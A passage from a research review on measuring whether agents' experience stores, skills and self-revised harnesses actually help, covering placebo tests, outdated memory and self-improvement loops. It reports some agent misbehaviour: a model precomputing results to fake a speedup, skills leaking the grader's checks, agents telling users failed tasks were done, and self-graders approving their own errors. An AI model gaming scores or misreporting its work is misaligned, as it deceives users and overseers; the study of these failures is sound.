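On ALFWorld, the frozen model gained 44.3 points from matching records and only 8.7 from mismatched ones, so most of the benefit depended on records that suited the task. On ScienceWorld, mismatched records produced 10.9 of the 15.6 points gained. Mismatched records still show the agent how to phrase commands and how the simulated world works, so they aren't a pure placebo. Testing records from an unrelated environment would separate these benefits from the effect of added text.

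The trained model doubled its success on ALFWorld when it could read its first attempt, even though all the first attempts had failed. Only the second attempt counted, so an extra chance to succeed can't explain the rise. The frozen model did not improve when it read its failed attempts, and neither version improved much on ScienceWorld.

If an agent's score drops sharply when its store is emptied, the agent depends on the store, but the drop can overstate the store's benefit. The model trained with records scored 47.9% on ScienceWorld with them and 3.1% without them. A version trained without records scored 14.6%, also without records at test time, so the advantage of training and testing with records is 33.3 points rather than 44.8.

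### Skills written by people and by models

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the author of the skills given to agents while keeping their format the same. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open during a task. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, agents solved 33.9% of tasks without skills and 50.5% with human-written ones. On a task about flood risk, a skill that named the standard statistical method and the code for it raised success from 1.9% to 68.5%. The average gain probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

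In three of the combinations, the models also wrote skills for themselves.

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Models scored 26 to 36 points higher with human-written skills than with skills they wrote themselves, so the presence of skill files alone can't explain the benefit. The comparison is weaker evidence about experience stores, because the self-written skills contained no lessons from completed episodes. The models wrote them after reading the task, with instructions not to solve it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a control with irrelevant text of the same length.

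Bad advice does not fully explain why self-written skills lowered scores. In 10 of 12 audited episodes with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. Claude Code sometimes used up the episode writing skills before it had produced an answer. If missing episodes count as failures, they could account for another one to three points of each loss. The clearest success came from leakage, because the skill listed the items that the checking program would inspect. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, so the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the procedure and the models tested.

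Agents can also overlook good skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which human-written skills to load, and when those skills were mixed with distracting ones. A placebo test should therefore record whether the agent opened each entry. If the agent never opened the real entry, replacing it with filler doesn't test whether its content is useful.

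### Swapping stores

A store from another run is a more natural placebo than filler, because it has the same style and similar length. The tester freezes two stores, gives each to both agents and runs all four combinations on the same held-out tasks. In an invented example, the success rates might be:

| | Store A | Store B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 54% |
| Agent B | 52% | 46% |

Store A is six points better with either agent, so its advantage comes from its content. Agent A is eight points better with either store, so that advantage comes from the model or the rest of the harness. If each agent did best with its own store, the entries might suit the model that wrote them. Swapping stores between two runs of the same agent tests how much chance differences in building a store affect the score.

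Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues similarly replaced the scripted expert's records with a larger model's. The frozen agent did equally well on ALFWorld and slightly better on ScienceWorld, so it didn't need records from one particular source.

*SReWAM* (2026) tested a system that controls a robot and keeps its memory as numbers instead of text. In the middle of an episode, the researchers kept the memory, cleared it or replaced it with one from another episode of the same task, while holding the current camera images and other inputs fixed. The system did best with its original memory on all four groups of tasks, but the differences weren't shown to be statistically significant.

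### Deleting single entries

*What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) points out that removing the whole store shows that the agent depends on it, but not which content is responsible. Deleting one entry at a time can identify that content, and gives more direct evidence than PAST-Bench's log checks.

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world and wrote down what they learned. One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible, but the world started with only 12 blocks, enough for two towers. Almost all of the 13 agents discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced more blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's memory files and ran the edited and intact agents five times on each of four goals. The average number of towers fell from six to two, while scores on the other three goals didn't change. A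 general effect of having less text in the prompt can't explain a drop on only one goal.

Erasing every mention was essential because, if two entries contain the same advice, deleting either one may have no effect, and a tester might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Overlapping entries should therefore be deleted together as well as separately. *ConMem* (2026) does the opposite, comparing a model's answers with one memory to its answers with none. This isolates the memory's direct effect but misses any benefit that depends on other entries. It also assesses an answer's quality separately from whether the memory changed the answer, because two answers can differ by chance.

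Most entries affect too few tasks to show up in an overall score. If the shop's agent retrieves a note for six of 200 requests, deleting the note can change the average by at most three points. The tester should repeat those six requests many times with and without the note. Testing 150 useless notes this way at the 5% significance level would flag seven or eight by chance, so the tester should retest any note that seems important with new attempts.

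Deleting an entry from a finished store measures only its direct effect. The entry may already have influenced the agent's actions in earlier episodes, and so the notes it wrote afterward. For example, later entries might repeat ReasoningBank's shortcut for estimating travel times. To measure the shortcut's full effect, the tester would have to block it when the agent first tries to store it, then rerun the rest of the sequence several times with and without the block.

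## Wrong, outdated and excessive entries

A store that helps at first can do harm later. The shop's agent may store a wrong sales total and copy it into later reports. It may store a correct note on where to find a menu, which becomes wrong when a software update moves the menu. It may store so many notes that a search for a useful one returns a useless one. An average over the whole run can hide such harm. If the store raises the success rate by eight points over the first 100 requests and lowers it by four points over the last 100, the average gain is still two points.

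### Mistakes that the agent approves

Outside a benchmark, an agent usually has no ground truth to check an episode against when it writes to its store, so a model has to grade the episode. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models approve their own mistakes. Each model answered factual questions and graded its answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers did not determine which answers were correct in the same way for every model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

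Asadolahi and colleagues call the consequence the *Echo Gap*. Wrong episodes receive inflated grades, which give them more influence. If the harness favours entries with high grades, it retrieves the wrong ones more often. If it searches only by similarity, the grade doesn't affect retrieval, but the agent is more likely to trust and copy a wrong entry when it sees the label "successful" next to it.

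Checking the grades against outside evidence improved them much more than asking a stronger model to correct them. Haiku's original grades for 300 answers had a correlation of only 0.22 with the truth. Corrections by GPT-5.4 raised this to 0.32, while a checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. The researchers attribute the difference to blind spots that the models share, since GPT-5.4's errors had a correlation of 0.31 with Haiku's. That figure is weak evidence, because both sets of errors are differences from the same truth, so even the errors of two unrelated judges would correlate somewhat.

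The researchers then tested a complete agent on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that the agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent read the four most similar past episodes with their grades, wrote a query, graded it and stored the new episode. Over two runs, it answered an average of 54.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.4% without a store. In a third version, the harness lowered an episode's grade if its query crashed, returned nothing, gave different results when repeated, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. The harness can check for these signs without knowing the correct answer, and 90% of the episodes it flagged were wrong. This version answered 56.9% of the questions correctly.

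Wrong grades thus seem to have lowered the score by about three points, but the agent still did slightly better with the self-graded store than with no store. Comparing the corrected store with no store is less fair, because an agent without a store could use the same warning signs to rewrite its query immediately.

### Do the mistakes multiply?

Asadolahi and colleagues also argue that mistakes in the store cause further mistakes, which then enter the store too. Let $e$ be the agent's error rate, $\ell$ the share of wrong episodes it approves and $s$ the share of correct episodes it approves. The share of approved episodes that are wrong is then

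$$p = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}$$

On BIRD, $\ell$ was 0.76 and $s$ was 0.90. The researchers estimated that the agent would fail 32% of the time if it retrieved no wrong entries, and that its error rate rises by 3.8 points for every 10-point rise in the share of wrong entries. An error rate of 32% gives $p = 28\%$. With the feedback from wrong entries included, $p$ settles at 45%, close to the observed 42%.

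This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent without a store failed 47.6% of the time, far more than 32%. With the same grading habits, that error rate gives $p = 43\%$, so a store that the agent filled but never read would have contained about as many mistakes. The case that mistakes multiply rests on the estimated rise in errors. Some of that rise could come from difficult databases, where past and new answers both tend to be wrong. The rise also appeared among questions of similar difficulty, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

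*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes a more direct form of repetition, in which an agent uses a wrong entry and writes the result back to the store. The store then holds several entries that seem to confirm one another but all have the same source. In four memory designs, the effect persisted after a correction and after 30 further queries that didn't reinforce the mistake. It did not occur when the agent could only read the store. The researchers planted the wrong answers, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. ReasoningBank's shortcut for travel times, which the agent kept reusing in later map tasks, is at least one example that nobody planted.

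### Lessons that apply too widely

A lesson that is right for the episode it came from can be wrong for others. For example, an agent might learn from a question about March's best sellers to leave out cancelled orders, then store the rule "always exclude cancelled orders". *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested lessons of this kind on four groups of tasks. The examples in the table are invented.

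| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| The original task and slight variations | Which products sold best in March? |
| New tasks that need the same lesson | Which jackets sold best in June? |
| Tasks that look similar but don't need it | How many orders did customers cancel in March? |
| Tasks the agent had already solved | Change the price of a jacket |

After each episode, the agent wrote a lesson $u$ in plain language. The researchers then compared the agent's scores with and without that lesson on each group $C$:

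$$\Delta_C(u) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\big[s(x, M \cup \{u\}) - s(x, M)\big]$$

Many lessons improved performance on new tasks that needed them but harmed it on similar-looking tasks that didn't. Broad lessons with no stated conditions did the most harm, both on the similar-looking tasks and on tasks the agent had already solved. Storing only lessons that had improved the episode they came from did not prevent errors from building up. Narrowing a harmful lesson could preserve its benefit, for example by adding "when the question is about sales" to a rule about cancelled orders.

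Tang and colleagues built a filter on these findings. It admits a lesson only if it raises the score on suitable tasks by at least three points, fails on at most 5% of tasks designed to expose overuse, and lowers the score on previously solved tasks by at most one point. Of 380 candidate lessons, the filter admitted 104 and rejected 101 others that had met the first condition. Those 101 failed on 22.8% of the overuse tasks, compared with 1.3% for the admitted lessons. This difference is partly due to the filter using those same failures to select lessons. Still, a developer who checked only whether lessons helped on suitable tasks would have stored nearly as many harmful lessons as good ones.

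With DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent with the full filter solved 39.8% of WebArena tasks. It solved 37.4% without the tests for overuse, and 36.7% with a model as judge instead of the true checker. However, the filter needs a true checker and, by default, 80 episodes to decide on one entry, because it runs 40 test tasks per lesson, each once with the lesson and once without.

### Conclusions drawn too early

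An agent can also store a correct observation and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had seven models spend several hours per task improving programs and machine-learning systems. Around the middle of an episode, the researchers copied the work, removed all notes and code comments, and gave the copy to a fresh agent. They then compared the fresh agent's next version of the program with that of the original agent, which had kept its memory. Memory raised the average score for six of the seven models, by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

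In a few cases, memory kept the agent using a poor approach. On a cryptography task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had tried the stronger algorithm once, found it slow and given it up. The agent that remembered this continued with a weaker method, while a fresh agent without the memory tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook it. In another task, GLM-5.2 kept refining its initial approach, while its fresh copy switched to a bolder version and scored clearly higher. The researchers selected these examples, and each compares only two continuations, so chance may have affected the results. Still, they show how a note such as "this method is slow" can do harm when the real problem was a poor first implementation.

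Lessons carried over to other tasks also had mixed effects. Each model wrote down lessons from one task in each category, then attempted 19 new tasks with and without them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017. Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds on one task trying to store and reuse earlier results, although the inputs rarely repeated.

A bad lesson can even raise the score. Gemini had learned to calculate a result during the warm-up phase and return it during the timed test. On a task about speeding up SHA-256, a standard function for computing digital fingerprints, this seemed to improve its best score by 0.620, but the function was no faster. A tester who looked only at scores would have credited the store with an improvement.

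### Hippo: eight attempts and one lesson

Song and colleagues designed Hippo to keep out bad lessons and stop the store from growing too large. The agent makes eight separate attempts at each task, all with the same retrieved lesson. A judge sorts the attempts into genuine successes, lucky successes and failures. If all eight are genuine successes, the store stays as it is. Otherwise, a model reflects on each attempt that failed or got lucky and then compares all eight. If most attempts succeeded, it turns the others' mistakes into warnings. If only a few succeeded, it looks for the decision that led to their success. If none did, it describes how they failed.

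A model compares the new lesson with related entries and discards it if it adds nothing. If the lesson replaces an older entry, the model deletes that entry. If two pieces of advice conflict, the model specifies in the new text when each applies. All other entries keep their exact wording.

One WebArena task asked which customer had completed the most orders. After eight attempts, some reflections recommended a report that counts each customer's orders, which can give the wrong answer because it includes orders of every status. Another recommended filtering the order list for completed orders. Hippo's lesson was to use the filtered list whenever the question specifies a status, and the report only when every status counts. On the next task, which asked for the second-most completed orders, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts, compared with two of eight without a store. The two tasks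 share a template, so this tests the lesson on a near copy of the first task.

The table shows average success rates over three runs.

| Agent | WebArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol | WebArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 64.2% | 81.5% | 33.8% |
| No store, more steps allowed | 65.1% | 82.6% | 36.4% |
| AWM | 64.0% | – | 33.3% |
| ReasoningBank | 64.4% | 82.5% | 34.6% |
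| Hippo | 72.9% | 88.5% | 42.5% |

Hippo gained 8.7 points on WebArena with both models, so its benefit doesn't seem to depend on the model being weak. Each figure averages all eight attempts at a task, and Hippo updates its store only after the eighth, so retrying can't explain the gain. The leaked grading rules described earlier may account for part of it.

Song and colleagues report that eight attempts at a WebArena task cost $1.93 without a store and $2.17 with Hippo, an increase of 12%. A shop owner who needs each request done only once would pay about 24 cents per request without a store, so learning with Hippo would cost roughly nine times as much.

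Comparing successes with failures seems useful. Tasks given a lesson drawn from both successes and failures gained between 13 and 56 points on average, depending on the mix. Tasks whose lesson came from eight failures gained only 3.3 points, but these tasks may have been harder, since they resembled ones the agent could not solve.

Hippo's success rate also depends on how it updates its store. With the same method of writing lessons, the agent solved 70.1% of WebArena tasks when it only added entries and 72.9% when it could also replace them. When a model could freely rewrite and merge old entries, the agent solved 54.6%, almost ten percentage points less than without a store. Free rewriting also ruined the Dynamic Cheatsheet run in which a single update deleted nearly all the text.

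### What happened over 400 tasks

To find out whether stores remain useful as they grow, Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a long sequence of programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. At several checkpoints, they tested the agent on the first 50 tasks of the sequence and on a fixed set of 50 unseen tasks, without changing the store.

AWM and ReasoningBank helped at first but later scored lower than the agent without a store on both sets, and did so sooner on the unseen tasks. Hippo scored higher than that agent throughout. The table shows the results after 400 tasks.

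| Store | Entries | First 50 tasks | 50 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of AWM and ReasoningBank on each set | 270 (AWM), 665 (ReasoningBank) | 62% | 60% |
| Hippo, adding entries only | – | 72% | 66% |
| Hippo | 83 | 86% | 82% |

On the unseen tasks, the version of Hippo that never deleted anything (middle row) was six points ahead of the better rival, and replacing entries added another 16. Most of Hippo's lead therefore seems to come from how it maintains its store, and the rest from how it writes or retrieves lessons.

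Song and colleagues give two possible reasons why the other stores declined. Newer entries may crowd out useful older ones, or wrong lessons may accumulate and mislead the agent. Comparing the number of entries can't separate these explanations, because the stores also differ in the quality of their lessons. Researchers could test for crowding directly by adding several hundred harmless but useless entries to a good store. If the score fell, that would show that crowding alone can do harm. They could also check whether the agent still retrieves the entries that once helped it with the first 50 tasks.

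This is good evidence that a store can become harmful after a promising start, but weaker evidence that Hippo is the best remedy. The researchers developed Hippo themselves and also chose the tasks. They tested all the stores on one task order, and other experiments have shown that changing the order can reverse a ranking. Each set has 50 tasks, so each task is worth two points. A 22-point lead is hard to attribute to chance in the test itself, but another order might have filled all the stores with different lessons.

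Song and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), that later adaptation can weaken an agent's earlier abilities even though the model's weights never change.

### When a tool changes without notice

A small store of correct lessons can still go out of date. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose tools changed without warning. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting through a calendar service that expected the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests". The agent could see the new name in the tool's definition, but on the next request it wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user that everything was arranged.

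The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Some changes affected names or permitted values. Others reversed or shifted a meaning, for example whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the highest. Six models each attempted the same final tasks under three conditions:

- *no experience*, with no earlier task
- *valid experience*, after an earlier task on the same version
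- *outdated experience*, after an earlier task on the other version

The changes went in both directions, so neither version was harder on average for the experienced agents. An outdated request never produced an error, but the agent could always look up the stored result or search the documentation. The documentation was either complete or incomplete. Incomplete documentation might describe priority as a number from 1 to 4 but omit whether 1 or 4 is the highest.

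| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

With incomplete documentation, an agent without experience had to guess whether January was month 0 or month 1. It always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when January was month 0. Agents with valid experience didn't have to guess. Agents with outdated experience didn't guess either, but they all used the old, incorrect meaning in their first attempt to save the data.

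If a share $q$ of the stored experiences is outdated, these figures give an expected success rate of $100 - 77q$ per cent. This falls below the 63% that agents reach without experience when $q$ exceeds 48%, so stored experience helps in this test only when the outdated share is smaller than that. With complete documentation, agents without experience do better, and the threshold is at most 24%.

The condition with incomplete documentation may make the agents look more careless than they were. In the earlier task, the user had told them what the values meant, for example that priority 4 was the highest. A human assistant would probably rely on that too. The results with complete documentation are stronger evidence of a fault in the agents, because they could have found the correct information with one search or already had it in the tool's definition.

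Experienced agents mostly failed because they stopped checking. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience always searched it before saving anything. At most 6% of experienced agents did, whether their experience was valid or not. The agents that used the old form and then looked at the stored result corrected the mistake in 94 of 97 cases. The others reported success. With complete documentation, the agent described the task as done in 347 of 348 failed episodes. If such an agent graded its own episodes, it would store the outdated method as a success, and the Echo Gap would make the problem worse.

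### Stored notes, more practice and possible remedies

In the main test, the earlier task was still part of the conversation. Xu and colleagues also tested storing the experience as a memory file, retrieved notes or a reusable script, using final tasks that the agent could hardly solve without its memory. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 points when it was in the conversation and by 20 to 30 points in the other forms. The smaller drops are the relevant ones for most experience stores. The agents with notes searched the documentation more often, which may be why their success fell less.

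With outdated experience in the conversation, success fell as the number of earlier tasks grew, from 46% after one to 33% after three and 26% after ten. With valid experience, it stayed between 97% and 100%, so a benchmark whose environment never changes would not show this decline.

The researchers tried several remedies, all with outdated experience in the conversation.

| Addition | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
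|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Notice that the service has changed | 50% | – |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | – |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the stored result | 91% | 69% |

The instruction failed in the system prompt because the agents followed it in the earlier task but almost never in the final one. It worked when placed next to the request, as long as the documentation contained the answer. Checking the result helped whether or not the documentation contained the answer, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. Returning the stored data automatically after every change took fewer calls than checking and raised success from 45% to 79% with complete documentation.

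### Why handwritten histories hide the cost

In many studies of agent memory, researchers write the agent's history themselves. Xu and colleagues compared such histories with the agent's own experience on the same tasks. Both kinds of history contained the correct request for the old version.

| Earlier task | Agents that checked their result | Success with outdated experience |
|---|---|---|
| Done by the agent | 30% | 46% |
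| Handwritten, with a final check | 84% | 88% |
| Handwritten, without a check | 17% | 58% |

People who write an example history by hand tend to include good habits, such as looking at the result before reporting success. The agent copies the habit along with the outdated request, and the check then reveals the mistake. Outdated experience appears to lower performance by only 11 points with such a history, but it lowers performance by 54 points with the agent's own experience. Agents that received a handwritten history without a check also did better than those with their own experience, so the check doesn't explain the whole difference.

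The study tested only small services that each changed in one detail, and it ran all the models in the same simple harness. A harness that always checks results would probably lose less. The researchers preregistered predictions for most of the tests with complete documentation, and those predictions held, but they preregistered none for the tests with incomplete documentation.

### What a test has to add

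To find out when a store becomes harmful, the tester can freeze a copy of it at several points, for example after 50, 100, 150 and 200 requests, and measure each copy's on-off gap on the same three sets of tasks. One set contains early requests from the run, to test whether the agent retains what it learned. Another contains held-out tasks.

For the remaining set, the tester has to change the environment without announcing it, for example by renaming a field in the shop's software or reversing the order of its priority levels. The test then compares the same three conditions as *Experience Rot*: no store, a store from the changed version and a store from the old one. The agent has to gather the experience in both stores itself.

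| Early requests | Held-out tasks | Changed environment | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap stays high | Gap falls | – | Lessons too specific, or applied too widely |
| Gap falls | Gap falls | – | Crowding or an accumulation of wrong lessons |
| Gap stays high | Gap stays high | Gap falls below zero | Outdated entries that the agent doesn't check |

The patterns are only a guide, because several problems can occur together. Deleting the suspected entries can then confirm the cause.

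## Agents that revise their own prompts, tools and code

Some systems change parts of the harness other than the experience store, by having a model rewrite the agent's standing instructions, its tools or the code that controls it. The model's weights still stay frozen. These changes can affect every later episode, whereas a stored note affects only the episodes in which the agent retrieves it.

Entries are added to most stores based on a single episode, whereas a system that revises the harness usually tests each new version on a batch of tasks before deciding whether to keep it. The system also saves versions in an archive, so a later revision can start from an older version if building on a newer one brings no improvement.

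### One generation, step by step

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into seven steps. Suppose the shop owner uses 100 of the 200 requests for training, 40 for validation and 60 for a final test, and the archive already holds eight versions of the agent.

1. *Select.* The program picks a parent from the archive, say version 5.
2. *Roll out.* Version 5 attempts the training requests, and the program saves the logs.
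3. *Analyse.* A model reads the logs and finds that the agent often copies sales totals before the report has finished loading.
4. *Mutate.* A coding agent edits a copy of version 5, adding a tool that waits for the report. The result is a candidate, version 9.
5. *Validate.* An optional cheap check confirms, for example, that the new code runs.
6. *Gate.* Version 9 attempts the 40 validation requests, and a rule decides whether it enters the archive.
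7. *Record.* The program saves the scores, the parent and the reason for the change.

The next generation starts again from step 1. After the last generation, the owner compares the version that has the best validation score with the original agent on the 60 test requests. The validation score can't replace this test, because the best score among many versions is partly due to luck.

### Three meanings of "compounding"

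Developers often call such gains compounding, but the word can refer to different results. Let $A_0$ be the original agent, $A_1$ and $A_2$ its successors after one and two rounds of revision, and $s(A)$ the expected score of agent $A$ on held-out tasks.

- *One gain* means that $s(A_1) > s(A_0)$.
- *Repeated gains* mean that $s(A_2) > s(A_1) > s(A_0)$, and so on for further rounds.
- *A gain in the ability to improve* means that $I_k(P_1, A) > I_k(P_0, A)$, where $I_k(P, A)$ is the gain that an improver $P$ achieves by making $k$ candidates from agent $A$, and $P_1$ is the revised improver.

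Only a rise in the agent's ability to improve itself could make progress accelerate. To test for this, the old and new improvers must start from the same agent and produce the same number of candidate revisions. Suppose a shop's agent raises its success rate on requests from 50% to 60% in one round and to 66% in the next. The agent has improved repeatedly, but the smaller second gain doesn't show that the improver got worse, because the remaining requests are harder. If the old improver takes an agent from 50% to 60% and the new one takes the same agent from 50% to 66%, the ability to improve has risen.

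*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that the gains from repeated revision must eventually shrink to zero whenever the score has an upper limit, as every success rate does. A flattening curve is therefore weak evidence about the improver.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof. The system starts from a simple coding agent with a command line and a basic file editor. In each of 80 iterations, it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A fixed procedure turns the parent's logs into a proposal for a new feature, and the parent writes that feature into its own code. The new agent enters the archive if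 it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The researchers also tested versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The table shows the best agent's success rate on the tasks used during the search.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any revision | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always revises the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
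| Original agent makes every revision | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always revises the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad revision became the starting point for all later ones, and the system gained three points on SWE-bench and did not improve on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. In the full system, the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

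When the original agent made every revision, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the agent becoming better at revising itself. The remaining 10 or 11 points are indirect evidence that the agent did become better at it. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference if the other versions vary as little. Part of the benefit may come from producing fewer broken agents. In the SWE-bench experiment, 51.3% of the full system's agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made the revisions.

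The search scores overstate the improvement on new tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which was not used in the search, success rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about two thirds as large as the one on the search tasks. Some revisions made the agent attempt a task several times and had a model choose the best solution. A baseline with the same budget would show how much of the gain came from those extra attempts.

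The revisions carried over unevenly to other models and benchmarks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the best agent from the SWE-bench search raised success on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5%. The best agent from the Polyglot search added only about one percentage point on Polyglot with either of two Claude models. When the agents switched benchmarks, the SWE-bench agent roughly doubled success on Polyglot, to 28.9%, and the Polyglot agent raised success on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 24.5%.

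### Sixteen revised agents, eight passes each

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested more thoroughly whether revision produces one lasting gain. They ran four methods for up to 20 generations with GPT-5.4. AHE always revises the newest version, even if it scores lower than earlier ones. A-Evolve revises the highest-scoring version and accepts only improvements. GEPA keeps versions that do best on at least one task. HyperAgents, from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), can also change parts of the revision procedure.

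Each method revised two harnesses, MiniSWE and Codex. It could edit MiniSWE's source code, but only outer parts of Codex such as prompts, skills and configuration. The benchmarks were τ³-Banking, with 97 customer-service tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2, with 89 command-line tasks. Every original and final agent attempted every task eight times.

The table shows changes from the original agent in percentage points. A task counts as gained if the final agent solved it at least once and the original agent never did, and as lost if the reverse is true.

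| Benchmark and harness | Method | Average success | Any-of-8 success | Tasks gained / lost | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | *Original* | *27.4%* | *54.6%* | – | $0.78 |
| | AHE | +5.4 | +11.3 | 15 / 4 | $0.89 |
| | HyperAgents | +5.2 | +3.1 | 13 / 10 | $0.82 |
| | A-Evolve | −1.2 | +1.0 | 7 / 6 | $0.69 |
| | GEPA | +0.8 | +4.1 | 10 / 6 | $0.99 |
| Banking, Codex | *Original* | *30.3%* | *56.7%* | – | $0.98 |
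| | AHE | +5.9 | +6.2 | 12 / 6 | $1.11 |
| | HyperAgents | +6.6 | +9.3 | 11 / 2 | $1.10 |
| | A-Evolve | −2.2 | +1.0 | 9 / 8 | $0.96 |
| | GEPA | −0.8 | −3.1 | 6 / 9 | $0.98 |
| Terminal, MiniSWE | *Original* | *65.9%* | *86.5%* | – | $0.77 |
| | AHE | +4.4 | +1.1 | 4 / 3 | $0.64 |
| | HyperAgents | +1.8 | −1.1 | 3 / 4 | $0.67 |
| | A-Evolve | +2.1 | 0.0 | 2 / 2 | $0.78 |
| | GEPA | +2.7 | +2.2 | 4 / 2 | $0.70 |
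| Terminal, Codex | *Original* | *69.9%* | *89.9%* | – | $0.89 |
| | AHE | +2.1 | +1.1 | 5 / 4 | $0.97 |
| | HyperAgents | +2.7 | −3.4 | 2 / 5 | $1.11 |
| | A-Evolve | −2.0 | −2.2 | 1 / 3 | $1.03 |
| | GEPA | −1.8 | −3.4 | 2 / 5 | $1.01 |

Average success, which the researchers call reliability, rose in 11 of the 16 cases. The variation between passes implies a standard error of roughly one to two points for each change, so only the five gains above four points are clearly distinguishable from chance. Each case is also a single run of the method, so another run might produce a better or worse agent.

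All 16 final agents solved some tasks they had failed before revision and failed some they had solved. Some of these changes would happen without any revision. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so two eight-attempt tests of the same agent would give different results for that task almost half the time.

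The logs show some real changes. On a task about recovering a damaged database, the original Codex agent destroyed a log file while inspecting it and failed all eight attempts. The version GEPA produced copied the file first and succeeded seven times. On a banking task, the version of Codex AHE produced opened only the first of the accounts the customer had asked for, and successes fell from five to zero.

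Eight of the 11 more reliable agents cost more per attempt than the original, but such an agent can still cost less overall if it needs fewer attempts. AHE's version of MiniSWE solved 56.7% of the banking tasks at least once in four attempts, while the original needed eight attempts to reach 54.6% and cost more in total. The search itself cost between $723 and $2,373 per case. On Terminal-Bench, AHE's version of MiniSWE saved about 13.5 cents per attempt, so the savings alone would repay its $853 search after about 6,300 attempts.

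### Test tasks and other benchmarks

On the test tasks, which were not used in the search, average success rose in 10 of the 16 cases. If every revision were useless and equally likely to raise or lower the score, ten or more rises would occur about 23% of the time. The sizes of the changes are a little more encouraging, as the published results imply an average gain across methods and harnesses of 2.6 points on the banking training tasks and 1.1 on the test tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the average gains are 2.9 points in training and 2.1 on the test tasks. AHE was the most consistent method, improving test-task success in all four of its cases by roughly 3 to 8 points.

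The researchers tested the final agents on other benchmarks without further revision. The banking agents attempted τ²-bench, which covers customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. The Terminal-Bench agents attempted DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. Any-of-8 success, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, fell for seven of eight agents on τ²-bench and rose for seven of eight on DeepSWE. The original agents' τ²-bench scores on this measure were already at least 96%, which left little room for improvement. Average success rose for five of the eight agents on τ²-bench but only two of the eight on DeepSWE, so the averages are not evidence of a general improvement.

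*Beneath the Surface* also includes something close to a placebo test for harness changes. The researchers split eight of the final agents' revisions in two and added each part separately to the original agent. For comparison, they added a generic reminder to check tools and verify results. Fifteen of the 16 parts did better than the reminder, so the content of the changes mattered. But the reminder was easy to beat, since it lowered success by 4.2 points with Codex on Terminal-Bench. Eleven of the 16 parts improved on the original agent.

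Combining useful changes doesn't always help. MiniSWE scored 34.4% on the banking tasks with only one part of the HyperAgents revision and 32.6% with the complete revision. Wang, Wang and colleagues used such findings to design their method, AGE, which had the highest average success in all four settings. They developed it from results on these same benchmarks, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

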